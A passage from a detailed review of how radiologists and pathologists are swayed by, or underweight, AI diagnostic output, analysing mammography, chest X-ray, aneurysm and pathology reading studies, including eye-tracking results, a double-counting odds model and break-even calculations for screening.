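| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch told RSNA that the team had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists but was surprised to see the effect in experts.

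Experience helped most when the false suggestion was too high. Inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of how strongly such suggestions pulled ratings upwards, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

These are the most dramatic figures in the literature on automation bias in mammography, but they need careful interpretation. The radiologists did not rate the same mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment cannot separate the errors that the suggestions caused from those the radiologists would have made anyway. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not necessarily mean a wrong decision about the patient, since "negative" and "benign", for instance, both normally lead back to routine screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the experiment measured responses to purported advice, not to a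 working product.

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), six breast radiologists in Pesapane's experiment read 200 examinations with real AI recommendations, 30% of which the researchers had moved up or down by one category without telling them. Radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own assessment. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first impression in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

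The first figure probably includes some mistakes that the radiologists would have made without the AI, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, if less searching were the whole explanation, forming an opinion first should have protected the radiologists much more than it did. Pesapane advises residents to read the image before opening the AI output and calls this the easiest protection available, but the experiment only weakly supports that advice.

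A reader can change an answer after seeing AI output without deferring to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents gave their reasons for revising a rating after seeing AI output. Some said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and a similar number said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, not the category, the main reason was trust in the AI.

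False prompts have misled readers outside breast imaging too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers searched 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), with and without AI. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group had only three readers, but the results agree with Dratsch's finding that experts resist false alarms better than novices do.

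### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

Experts may be more vulnerable when the software misses a cancer. A University of Nottingham team examined both kinds of AI error in experienced readers and reported the results in a conference abstract, then in *Radiology* in July 2026. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the British national screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. An eye tracker recorded their gaze while they read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit, a commercial program set to mark any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

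The researchers deliberately included many cases that the program had got wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and put false prompts on 14 normal cases. It had correctly marked another 26 cancers and left 6 normal cases unmarked. Pathology or three years of follow-up established who had cancer.

| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 AI misses | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on the 14 cases with false prompts | 21% | 39% |
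| Fixations per second on AI misses | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of a fixation on cases with false prompts | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

The median reader went from catching 10 of the 14 cancers to five or six. This is a large loss among experienced readers, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it (p = 0.002).

With AI, readers recalled fewer of the healthy women whose images the software had marked. This specificity result does not fit the view that readers simply follow prompts, which would have led them to recall more of these women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something for recall when reading alone. Only two did so with AI, although the program had put three marks on the image.

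Taib and colleagues infer that readers may dismiss false prompts. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, goes further and calls readers' scepticism reasonably well calibrated. But the readers may have been following the software less obviously. The three marks on that mammogram had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A reader who was already worried about an area might find a score of 10 reassuring. Marks can also reassure readers about unmarked areas, so someone who was suspicious of one might have dismissed the concern.

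Readers may instead have become less willing to recall anyone. Without AI, the median reader recalled 79% of the normal cases with false prompts and 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. On these 28 cases, unaided readers were therefore recalling most women and could not tell the healthy ones from those with cancer. With AI, the figures fell to 61% and 39%. Adding up medians is crude, but it suggests that the typical reader made about 13 correct decisions out of 28 without AI and 11 with it. Much of the lost sensitivity therefore came with a gain in specificity. This was still a poor trade, because a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary recall.

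A general reluctance to recall should also have lowered sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the software marked correctly, unless the marks offset this effect. A control group that read the set twice without AI would have shown whether readers become more cautious the second time.

Accounts of the eye-tracking results conflict. AuntMinnie reports shorter fixations on the cancers that the AI missed, and Pesapane writes that readers spent less time looking at them. The conference abstract reports the shorter fixations on cases with false prompts. The *Radiology* paper agrees with the abstract, since the researchers, in a passage quoted by Hall, interpret the finding as "a quicker, more superficial review" of false prompts. Readers made fewer fixations per second on the cancers that the AI missed. Correct AI output did not change how readers fixated.

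The changes in gaze were also small. A drop of 0.03 fixations per second amounts to about one fewer pause in a 30-second reading. Losing one pause could matter if it would have fallen on the tumour, but it seems too small a change to explain why readers missed almost half the cancers they had caught alone. Lower suspicion or a higher threshold for recall probably caused much of the loss. The researchers, however, put more weight on reduced search.

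All ten readers worked without AI first and with AI second, so anything else that changed over the six weeks could have affected the comparison. Remembering the cases would more likely have raised sensitivity than lowered it, so memory is a poor explanation for the main result. A change in the readers' willingness to recall women is harder to rule out. The readers also had little experience with AI, and the study tested only one company's product. The AI made errors in 28 of the 60 cases, which made the set very unlike routine screening. Only six normal cases had no AI marks, too few to show how often a correct absence of prompts prevents a healthy woman from being recalled.

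Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers choose thresholds that minimize AI misses, because readers can dismiss false prompts. They also want no increase in prompts, since the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. These aims conflict for any given program, because a lower threshold produces more marks, so achieving both would require a more accurate program.

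### When following the software is a mistake

Lower sensitivity on cancers the AI misses does not by itself prove automation bias. A reader who gives the software any weight will sometimes drop a correct suspicion because no prompt appeared. Alberdi and colleagues raise this objection to their own findings and allow that relying on the absence of prompts may be rational. Each set of cases in the original trial had contained one or two unmarked cancers among six to eleven unmarked normal cases. The new set had nine among 18. Readers who had learned in the trial that an unmarked image was fairly safe to treat as normal were applying a sensible rule to cases selected to make it fail.

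The cost of such a rule depends on *m*, the share of cancers that the software misses:

Sensitivity with prompts = (1 − *m*) × sensitivity on marked cancers + *m* × sensitivity on missed cancers

In the London experiment *m* was two-thirds, and in the Nottingham study it was 35% (14 of 40). The overall loss would be smaller in a clinic where the software missed fewer cancers.

Those who worry about over-reliance can answer that readers do not seem to notice when the software gets worse. Only ten of the 20 readers in the CAD experiment returned the final questionnaire. Four of those ten thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, although it had missed about twice as many. Five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting. A rule that was sensible for the old program became a bad one without these readers noticing.

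In their later handbook chapter, *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the use of such tools as a trade-off between gains for some patients and damage to others. If PRAIM's safety net helped radiologists find more cancers than its "normal" tags led them to miss, the programme would still increase detection overall, but the women whose cancers were missed because of the tags would have been better off without the software.

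## The view that readers give AI too little weight

Readers can do badly by ignoring correct prompts as well as by following wrong ones. Nikhil Agarwal and Tobias Salz, economists at MIT, and their co-authors argue that radiologists give AI output too little weight and so gain almost nothing from software that outperforms most of them. They also argue that AI can make a reader worse because radiologists treat its result as new evidence even when much of it comes from the image they have just read.

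### Better software without better reading

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals, and 33 were staff radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare system. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before.

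The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 deep-learning model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of several findings. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on its accuracy and its output for 50 example cases. In a survey at the end, only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate, so open distrust is unlikely to explain much of the results.

The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Every radiologist read cases in all four resulting conditions. For each finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a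 cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience. The specialists read all 324 cases with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

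By that standard, CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A good statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. The radiologists did respond to the AI. When they could see its probabilities, the gap between those and their own shrank by about 18%. But their average distance from the specialists' verdict barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.229, a difference smaller than its standard error. Clinical history reduced the distance by 0.009, or 4%, a small but statistically significant gain.

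The specialists had read the same clinical notes, which may explain some of that gain. When the researchers replaced the specialists' verdict with that of other participants who had seen only the X-ray, the benefit of clinical history disappeared.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same experiment with a different measure. He used all 15 assessments for which the AI made a prediction and counted a reading as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, or about one more correct reading in 190. Some of the radiologists were seeing the case for the second time when they saw the AI's prediction, so the gain may not all be due to the AI.

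Seeing the AI's predictions did not change radiologists' accuracy on average, because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. It made them more accurate when the AI put the probability of a finding close to zero, but less accurate when the prediction fell in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that the finding was absent. Someone who used information correctly would not, on average, do worse with more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake radiologists were making.

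### Weighing two opinions

Their model works in odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The reader starts with the odds from their own reading, and the AI's prediction then multiplies them by some factor:

Final odds = (own odds)^*d* × (AI factor)^*b*

The AI factor is a likelihood ratio. If the AI gives a certain score four times as often to patients with the finding as to patients without it, the factor for that score is 4. The exponent *d* is the weight on the reader's own evidence, and *b* is the weight on the AI's. Evidence counts fully when its exponent is 1 and not at all when it is 0. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when *b* is smaller than *d* and automation bias when *b* is larger.

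The correct AI factor depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose the AI's score is high because of a cloudy patch that the radiologist has already taken into account. The score then adds little new information, so the correct factor is close to 1, even if the same score would be very informative to someone who had not looked at the image. A reader who uses the larger, stand-alone factor counts the patch twice. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect, and a plainer name is overlap neglect.

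The researchers estimated the weights using the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases both with and without AI. They took each radiologist's own odds from the unaided reading. To find the correct factor for each case, they used a machine-learning method to estimate how likely the specialists were to confirm a finding, given both the radiologist's unaided report and the AI's prediction. They then compared three versions of the model, two of which assumed that readers allow for the overlap. The version that assumed readers ignore it fitted far better, with weights of 0.88 for the radiologist's own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's.

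The clearest sign of overlap neglect came from AI predictions between 20% and 60%. On average, radiologists who saw such a prediction raised their own probability, although using it correctly would have lowered it. The specialists judged about 15% of the findings in the main analysis to be present, so an AI probability of 30%, taken alone, suggests a higher than usual risk. But if the radiologist has already noticed something suspicious and the AI gives only 30% after analyzing the same spot, the result may be mildly reassuring.

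Showing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.042 in the 22.5% of readings where the stand-alone factor and the correct factor pointed in opposite directions. It reduced the error by 0.095 in the 25.1% where the stand-alone factor pointed the right way and was no stronger than the correct one. In the remaining 52.4%, the stand-alone factor pointed the right way but was too strong, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by their share of readings, the three changes almost cancel out.

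These results also reduce the apparent conflict with concerns about automation bias. A radiologist can give the AI too little weight in general and still move too far towards it, or in the wrong direction, on a particular case.

### How double counting can do harm

Judging by their recommendations, the radiologists considered an unnecessary follow-up about half as bad as a missed finding (the median across both main findings). For someone with those priorities, follow-up is worthwhile when the odds of a finding are above 0.5, a probability of one in three.

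In an invented group of 140 patients, every X-ray shows the same faint patch. Forty patients have the finding and 100 do not, so a careful radiologist puts the odds at 0.40. The AI gives every patient a score with a stand-alone factor of 4, but that score is based only on the patch. The radiologist's odds already account for the patch, so the correct factor is 1. For simplicity, the radiologist's own evidence has its full weight in this example.

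| How the radiologist uses the AI | Factor applied | Final odds | Probability | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not see it | None | 0.40 | 29% | No |
| Allows for the overlap | 1 | 0.40 | 29% | No |
| Double counts, full weight on the AI | 4 | 1.60 | 62% | Yes |
| Double counts, weight of 0.26 on the AI | 4^0.26 = 1.43 | 0.57 | 36% | Yes |

If an unnecessary follow-up counts as one unit of harm and a missed finding as two, the radiologist without AI misses 40 findings, for a total harm of 80. The radiologist who double counts sends everyone for follow-up, including 100 people who do not need it, for a total harm of 100. Although the AI's score was accurate within its limits and the radiologist gave it only about a quarter of its stand-alone weight, the patients as a group were worse off.

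Suppose instead that there is no double counting: the AI has detected something the radiologist could not see, so 4 is the correct factor. A radiologist who starts at 0.40 should move to 1.60 and recommend follow-up. With the low weight they reach only 0.57, but that is still enough to recommend it. A radiologist who starts at 0.20 should move to 0.80 and recommend follow-up, but they reach only 0.29 and do not. They make the same decision they would have made without the AI.

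Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader who only underweights the AI always moves in the right direction and never overshoots, so whenever the AI changes their decision, it changes it for the better. The proof requires readers to give their own evidence exactly full weight. The estimated weight is slightly lower, at 0.88, and a reader who discounts their own evidence can sometimes choose follow-up when they should not. Even so, underweighting the AI could not by itself reproduce the harm that the researchers saw with middling predictions, whereas underweighting combined with double counting could.

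Urging radiologists to trust the software more could therefore backfire while they still count the same evidence twice, because a low weight on the AI limits the resulting error. In the example with the patch, a radiologist who starts at 0.30 and double counts ends at 0.43, below the threshold for follow-up, if they give the AI the low weight. If they give it full weight, they end at 1.20 and wrongly recommend follow-up.

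### How far the estimates can be trusted

The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the figures of 0.26 and 0.88 suggest. Those figures are based on the probabilities that radiologists reported, without adjustment, but a radiologist who says 70% may be right more or less often than that. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided reports for this, the weights were 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence, which is hardly any neglect by their definition. The version of the model with overlap neglect still fitted best, so the evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect.

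The 0.26 weight on the stand-alone factor should be treated with caution for another reason. A radiologist who discounted every AI score to allow for overlap with their own evidence would also appear to give the AI a low weight. A uniform discount isn't foolish, though it is crude because the overlap differs from case to case.

The result also depends on the reference standard. When the standard was the combined opinion of the other participants instead of that of the five specialists, CheXpert was better than only 43% to 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. This comparison may be unfair to the AI, since any mistake that most participants shared would count as correct. But if the software was about as good as a typical participant, radiologists had less reason to defer to it. The AI's advantage was also smaller (61%) in cases where the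 specialists' opinion was clearly above or below 50%.

The formula may be wrong in some respects. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 US residents to judge whether people in photographs were over 21 and to revise their answers after an AI recommendation. Participants changed their answers most when the recommendation contradicted a confident belief, whereas a formula of this kind predicts relatively small changes from a confident starting point. Two other updating rules fitted the data better. The participants were laypeople, and the AI told them only which answer was more likely, so the result may not carry over to radiologists who see probabilities. However, it resembles a pattern in the chest X-ray data, where the harm from AI occurred among radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent.

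CheXpert is old by the standards of the field, and a better model might have produced a different result. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, used mathematics to study how improvements in AI affect people who double count. If the overlap between the person's information and the AI's is small, even a weak system helps. If it is moderate, a weak system makes people worse, but a strong enough one makes them better. If it is large, giving people the AI's advice is never the best arrangement, and it is better for them to work unaided until the AI is good enough to take over the task. According to this theory, greater accuracy does little to reduce the overlap if the software keeps using the same information. A program that also read clinical notes or earlier scans would have more to add to what a radiologist sees in the image, unless the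 radiologist had them too.

The working conditions were only partly realistic. Teleradiologists normally read images remotely on a similar interface, and the participants agreed with the specialists about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally reported the cases. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference to their performance. But these were old cases, so no patient depended on the answer, and the radiologists entered structured probabilities, which they do not do in an ordinary report. They also could not learn from months of using the software. Chest X-rays of patients with suspected disease also differ greatly from breast screening images, almost all of which are normal.

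### Sending each case to the radiologist or to the software

If radiologists combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment so badly, a hospital might do better to use the two separately. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI's prediction were used to assign each case to the software alone, a radiologist who could see the prediction, or a radiologist who could not. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost $10 per patient and the software cost nothing, and tried a wide range of values for the harm of a missed finding.

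The AI alone did better than a radiologist with access to it when it was confident that a finding was absent, and an unaided radiologist did better than the AI when it was uncertain, so combining the two was seldom the best option. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly all cases if a missed finding costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should handle up to 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The version of this policy that made the fewest costly errors was more accurate than unaided radiologists and saved about $4.90 of the $10 in radiologist time.

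Agarwal and colleagues say it is best for radiologists and AI to work separately unless training or experience can correct the mistakes radiologists make when using the AI's predictions. If radiologists used the predictions correctly, the calculation would assign them many more cases with AI support once a missed finding cost more than about $100.

The calculation also depends on simplifications that a real department could not make. It treats one finding at a time, but a single X-ray can show several, and the software might be confident about one and unsure about another. It assumes that radiologists who received only the cases the software found difficult would read them as they read a mixture. But they might infer that the software was unsure about these cases and become more suspicious. The result also depends on judging accuracy by the specialists' verdict, because a standard less favourable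 to the AI would probably send it fewer cases. The researchers derived the policy from existing data and did not try it on radiologists, so it remains a proposal until trials test this division of work.

One of the co-authors, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, has since argued more broadly for separating the roles of AI and radiologists, in an editorial with the physician-scientist Eric Topol that RSNA (2025) announced. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said. Their proposals divide the work by stage as well as by case. In one arrangement, which AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* describes, the AI gathers clinical context from the patient's records and the radiologist then interprets the image. In another, the radiologist records detailed findings and the AI condenses them into a summary with diagnoses and recommendations. Neither gives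 the radiologist a second opinion on the image, so little evidence gets counted twice. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar says "we're not there yet" on AI taking over the full range of routine work.

### Flags from software and flags from colleagues

The best evidence that readers give AI too little weight in breast screening comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which an examination went to a consensus panel if either of two radiologists or the software, Insight MMG, flagged it. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) compared how the panel handled flags from different sources among 54,991 women. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

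| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 28.3 |

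The first two rows are fairly comparable, because in each, only one reader out of three had raised a concern. The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman when that reader was a radiologist. Yet the software's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers from a third as many recalls.

In the next two rows, where one radiologist had flagged an examination, agreement from a second radiologist raised the number of cancers found per 100 flags from 0.5 to 1.4, and agreement from the software raised it to 9.7. Yet the panel recalled women more often when the second opinion came from a radiologist. Missed cancers cannot plausibly explain the difference between 1.4 and 9.7. To reach 9.7 per 100, the group flagged by two radiologists would have needed another 52 cancers among the 269 women the panel did not recall, although only nine of the 360 women it did recall had cancer.

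Dembrower and colleagues conclude that radiologists relied less on the software than on each other and that this may hide some of the benefit of AI in screening. They also speculate that radiologists elsewhere would underestimate the software in the same way. Lunit, which makes the software and has an obvious interest in this explanation, attributes the result to a "trust gap" in its press release *Despite strong performance from AI, fewer recalls from AI-flagged cases* (2025).

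The figures show that the panel treated the two kinds of flag differently, but not that it missed cancers as a result, because the panel looked at the images and chose whom to recall. The 22% applies only to the 86 women who seemed most suspicious on a second look, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 1,800 women the panel cleared had cancer. If two of those 1,800 had cancer, recalling them all would have meant 900 recalls for each cancer found, and the panel was right not to recall them. If instead 20 of the 200 most suspicious women it cleared had cancer, the panel made a serious mistake. The recall rate and the share of recalls that found cancer would be the same in either case.

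The additional readers at the Hungarian clinic dismissed the software's flags about as often as the Swedish readers did. These dismissals could reflect good judgement or mistrust of the software, but neither study reports what happened to the women whose flags the readers dismissed.

The panel may also have had good reasons to hesitate. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that examinations flagged only by the software may contain signs less obvious to a radiologist. A panel that cannot see what caused the flag has little to act on, even if it thinks well of the software. Part of the contrast may also come from the panel deferring too much to colleagues. When two radiologists had flagged an examination and the software had not, the panel recalled more than half of the women, and 39 out of 40 of those recalled did not have cancer.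 Recalling fewer women in that group would have narrowed the gap even if the panel had treated the software the same way.

Interval cancers could settle whether the panel cleared women it should have recalled. The researchers plan to count them when follow-up ends, including those in women whose examinations only the software had flagged.

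## Whether harm seen in reading tests carries over to the clinic

In the Nottingham eye-tracking study, Taib and colleagues measured a 32-point loss of sensitivity that applies only to cancers the AI missed. The net effect in a clinic depends on how many cancers the software misses there and how much the prompts help readers find the others. Readers may also behave differently when real patients depend on them.

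### The break-even calculation

If *m* is the share of cancers that the AI misses, prompts raise overall sensitivity only when

(1 − *m*) × gain on cancers the AI finds > *m* × loss on cancers the AI misses

Dividing both sides by 1 − *m* gives the smallest gain that offsets a given loss. The results for a 32-point loss are below.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Gain needed on the cancers it finds |
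|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 8.0 points |
| 35% (14 of 40, as in Nottingham) | 17.2 points |

In the invented programme from the first section, 60 of 10,000 women had cancer and the software flagged 54 of them. If readers' detection of the other six fell by 32 points, they would miss about two more cancers, and finding two more of the 54 would offset that. On the Nottingham set, the same drop would mean four or five more missed cancers, which readers would have to offset among the 26 that the software found. If they already caught 85% of those 26 unaided, fewer than four would be left to find, so they could not make up the difference.

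The Nottingham figure is only illustrative here, because the formula requires readers' average loss and 32 points is the gap between two medians, from ten readers and 14 deliberately chosen cancers. The loss may also depend on *m*. Readers who learn that their software rarely misses anything may search less carefully when it marks nothing, so the loss could grow as *m* shrinks. But very good software may miss only cancers that people would miss too, in which case the loss would be small.

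Results from ScreenTrustCAD suggest that the software's miss rate, *m*, can be fairly low in practice. Of the 235 cancers found among recalled women, the software flagged 217 (92%) and missed 18. Its true miss rate was probably higher than 8%, because this count leaves out cancers that were found after a negative screen.

### Rare disease and real patients

Cancer is much rarer in screening than in most reading tests, and this affects how people read images. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added test cases to the ordinary work of a 14-radiologist practice, where only about 1% of cases showed cancer even with the additions. Six of the radiologists also took a laboratory test in which cancer was common. Radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

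Radiologists can perform very differently in reading tests than in the clinic. Screening radiologists at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden originally caught 61% of the cancers in a set of 758 mammograms and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Three other radiologists later read the same images in a test where half the women had cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. When they read the images again with AI output, using a threshold chosen for ordinary screening, they caught 75% and cleared 86%.

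With AI, these readers missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found only 16 that they had missed. Even with AI, they still found more cancers than the original radiologists, who had read under real conditions with earlier images and notes on symptoms. The AI seems to have moved the test readers part of the way back towards normal screening behaviour.

Something similar may have happened in Nottingham, where the median unaided reader recalled 79% of the healthy women whose images had false prompts. No screening programme could work if its readers recalled women this readily. Their 71% sensitivity for cancers the AI missed was therefore probably higher than it would have been in a clinic, so readers there would have had less sensitivity to lose by relying on the prompts.

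The rarity of cancer could also make the loss worse. If the software in the invented programme again flags 5% of women without cancer, only 6 of the 9,449 women it does not flag have cancer, or about one in 1,575. In the Nottingham set, 14 of the 20 cases that counted as AI negatives had cancer. A radiologist who works for months with software like that in the invented programme has good reason to relax when it marks nothing. The Nottingham readers had little experience with AI and had not had time to form that habit. The loss per missed cancer could therefore be smaller or larger in practice than in the test.

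Readers probably also recall fewer cases when they are responsible for real patients. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced radiologists recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of cases in a laboratory test with no limit on recalls. The corresponding rate in Australian practice is 10% for a woman's first screen. The researchers suggest that the readers recalled so many cases because they knew their decisions would not affect patient care, and because they may have expected more abnormalities than usual.

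That test also withheld earlier mammograms, which help radiologists tell new abnormalities from ones that have been there for years. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies of earlier images report fewer false positives and no change in sensitivity. However, the review *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists’ observer performance?* identified 15 studies, only seven of which examined sensitivity and specificity, and their methods varied widely. If the general pattern holds, earlier images would already provide some of AI's improvement in specificity in the clinic, but they would offer less protection against the AI's misses.

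### Whether a second reader catches the error

In many European programmes, a second reader might find a cancer that the first reader missed because of the AI. How well this works depends on whether the second reader has seen the same AI output.

The table shows how often two readers would both miss a cancer that the AI had missed, if each performed like the median Nottingham reader and they made their mistakes independently.

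| Who sees the AI output | Calculation | Both readers miss the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reader | 0.29 × 0.29 | 8% |
| One reader | 0.61 × 0.29 | 18% |
| Both readers | 0.61 × 0.61 | 37% |

The pair's sensitivity falls by 29 points if both readers use the AI, almost as much as a single reader's, but by only 9 points if one reads without it. Real readers tend to overlook the same difficult cancers, so actual pairs would do worse than this in all three situations. Most women in the AI group of MASAI had only one reader, so they lacked this safeguard.

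Detecting some cancers does depend on a human reader. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists found 105 cancers and the software led to the detection of another 10. Replacing one of the radiologists with the software would have left four or five of the 115 undetected.

Second readers may also be more willing to correct software than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms that either a person or an AI program had already marked. The radiologists knew which for half of the cases. The odds that they would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. However, most of these corrections removed false prompts, and the radiologists also dismissed 13 correct AI marks. Doubting AI marks does little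 to catch cancers that were never marked. In the 52 readings where the first reader, human or AI, had missed a cancer, the second reader found it only 20 times.

### Time pressure

Radiologists in a busy department have less time to question the software. The most direct experiment on time pressure comes from pathology, where specialists examine tissue instead of scans. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with predictions from a real AI model. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

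An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts switched to the other side of 25% to agree with the software. Of these switches, 38 made a correct answer wrong and 29 made a wrong answer correct.

Harmful switches made up about 7% of estimates (19 of 280) both with and without the countdown. But when experts made a harmful switch under the countdown, their estimate was further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. They also generally moved slightly closer to the AI's predictions when time was short.

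The 7% figure is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have deferred to the AI more than 7% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. But people's estimates vary when they repeat a task, so some of the 38 switches would probably have happened without any AI.

Although harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, the AI reduced the average error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Counting only harmful switches would have misrepresented the AI's overall effect on accuracy.

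Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from a heavy caseload, not from a clock on the screen. Their experiment suggests that individual mistakes may be worse when readers hurry, but 38 switches are too few to show whether such mistakes become more common.

### Which readers gain and which lose

An average effect close to zero can hide large effects on individuals. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes a 2024 analysis by researchers at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. They used data on 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray project in the previous section, covering 15 diagnostic tasks such as detecting a collapsed lung. For each radiologist, they measured the average distance between the probability the radiologist gave for a finding and the reference probability, on a 0-to-100 scale.

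Across all 15 tasks, the effect of AI ranged from a 1.4-point improvement for one radiologist to a 1.3-point decline for another. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. In judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

Some of this spread is luck, so the researchers pulled extreme results towards the average before comparing groups. Even then, performance improved by 0.47 points for the half of the radiologists who benefited more and worsened by 0.36 points for the other half.

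The researchers then used years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to predict who would benefit, but the prediction failed. Radiologists with the higher predicted benefit improved by 0.07 points and those with the lower by 0.09, a difference easily explained by chance.

Diagnostic skill did not reliably predict the benefit either. A radiologist who does badly on some cases partly through bad luck will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI. If researchers use the same readings to measure both skill and benefit, the AI will seem to help weak readers most. The team found this pattern, but it was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. The same error could exaggerate reports that the best readers lose the most from prompts.

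The AI's accuracy on a case was a better predictor of how much the AI helped radiologists. They gained more when its prediction was closer to the truth, both across all tasks combined and on half of the individual tasks.

This seems to conflict with experiments in which experience protected readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false prompts swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But readers who rely less on the AI avoid some of its mistakes and also miss some of its corrections, so experience could reduce the harm from wrong output without increasing the overall benefit. This explanation would reconcile the results, but the chest X-ray analysis did not test it.

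Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the senior researchers, argues that AI assistance should be personalized. Since neither experience nor skill predicted which radiologists would benefit, a hospital would probably have to test each radiologist with and without AI, on enough cases to distinguish a real effect from chance.

### Residents who trusted the AI

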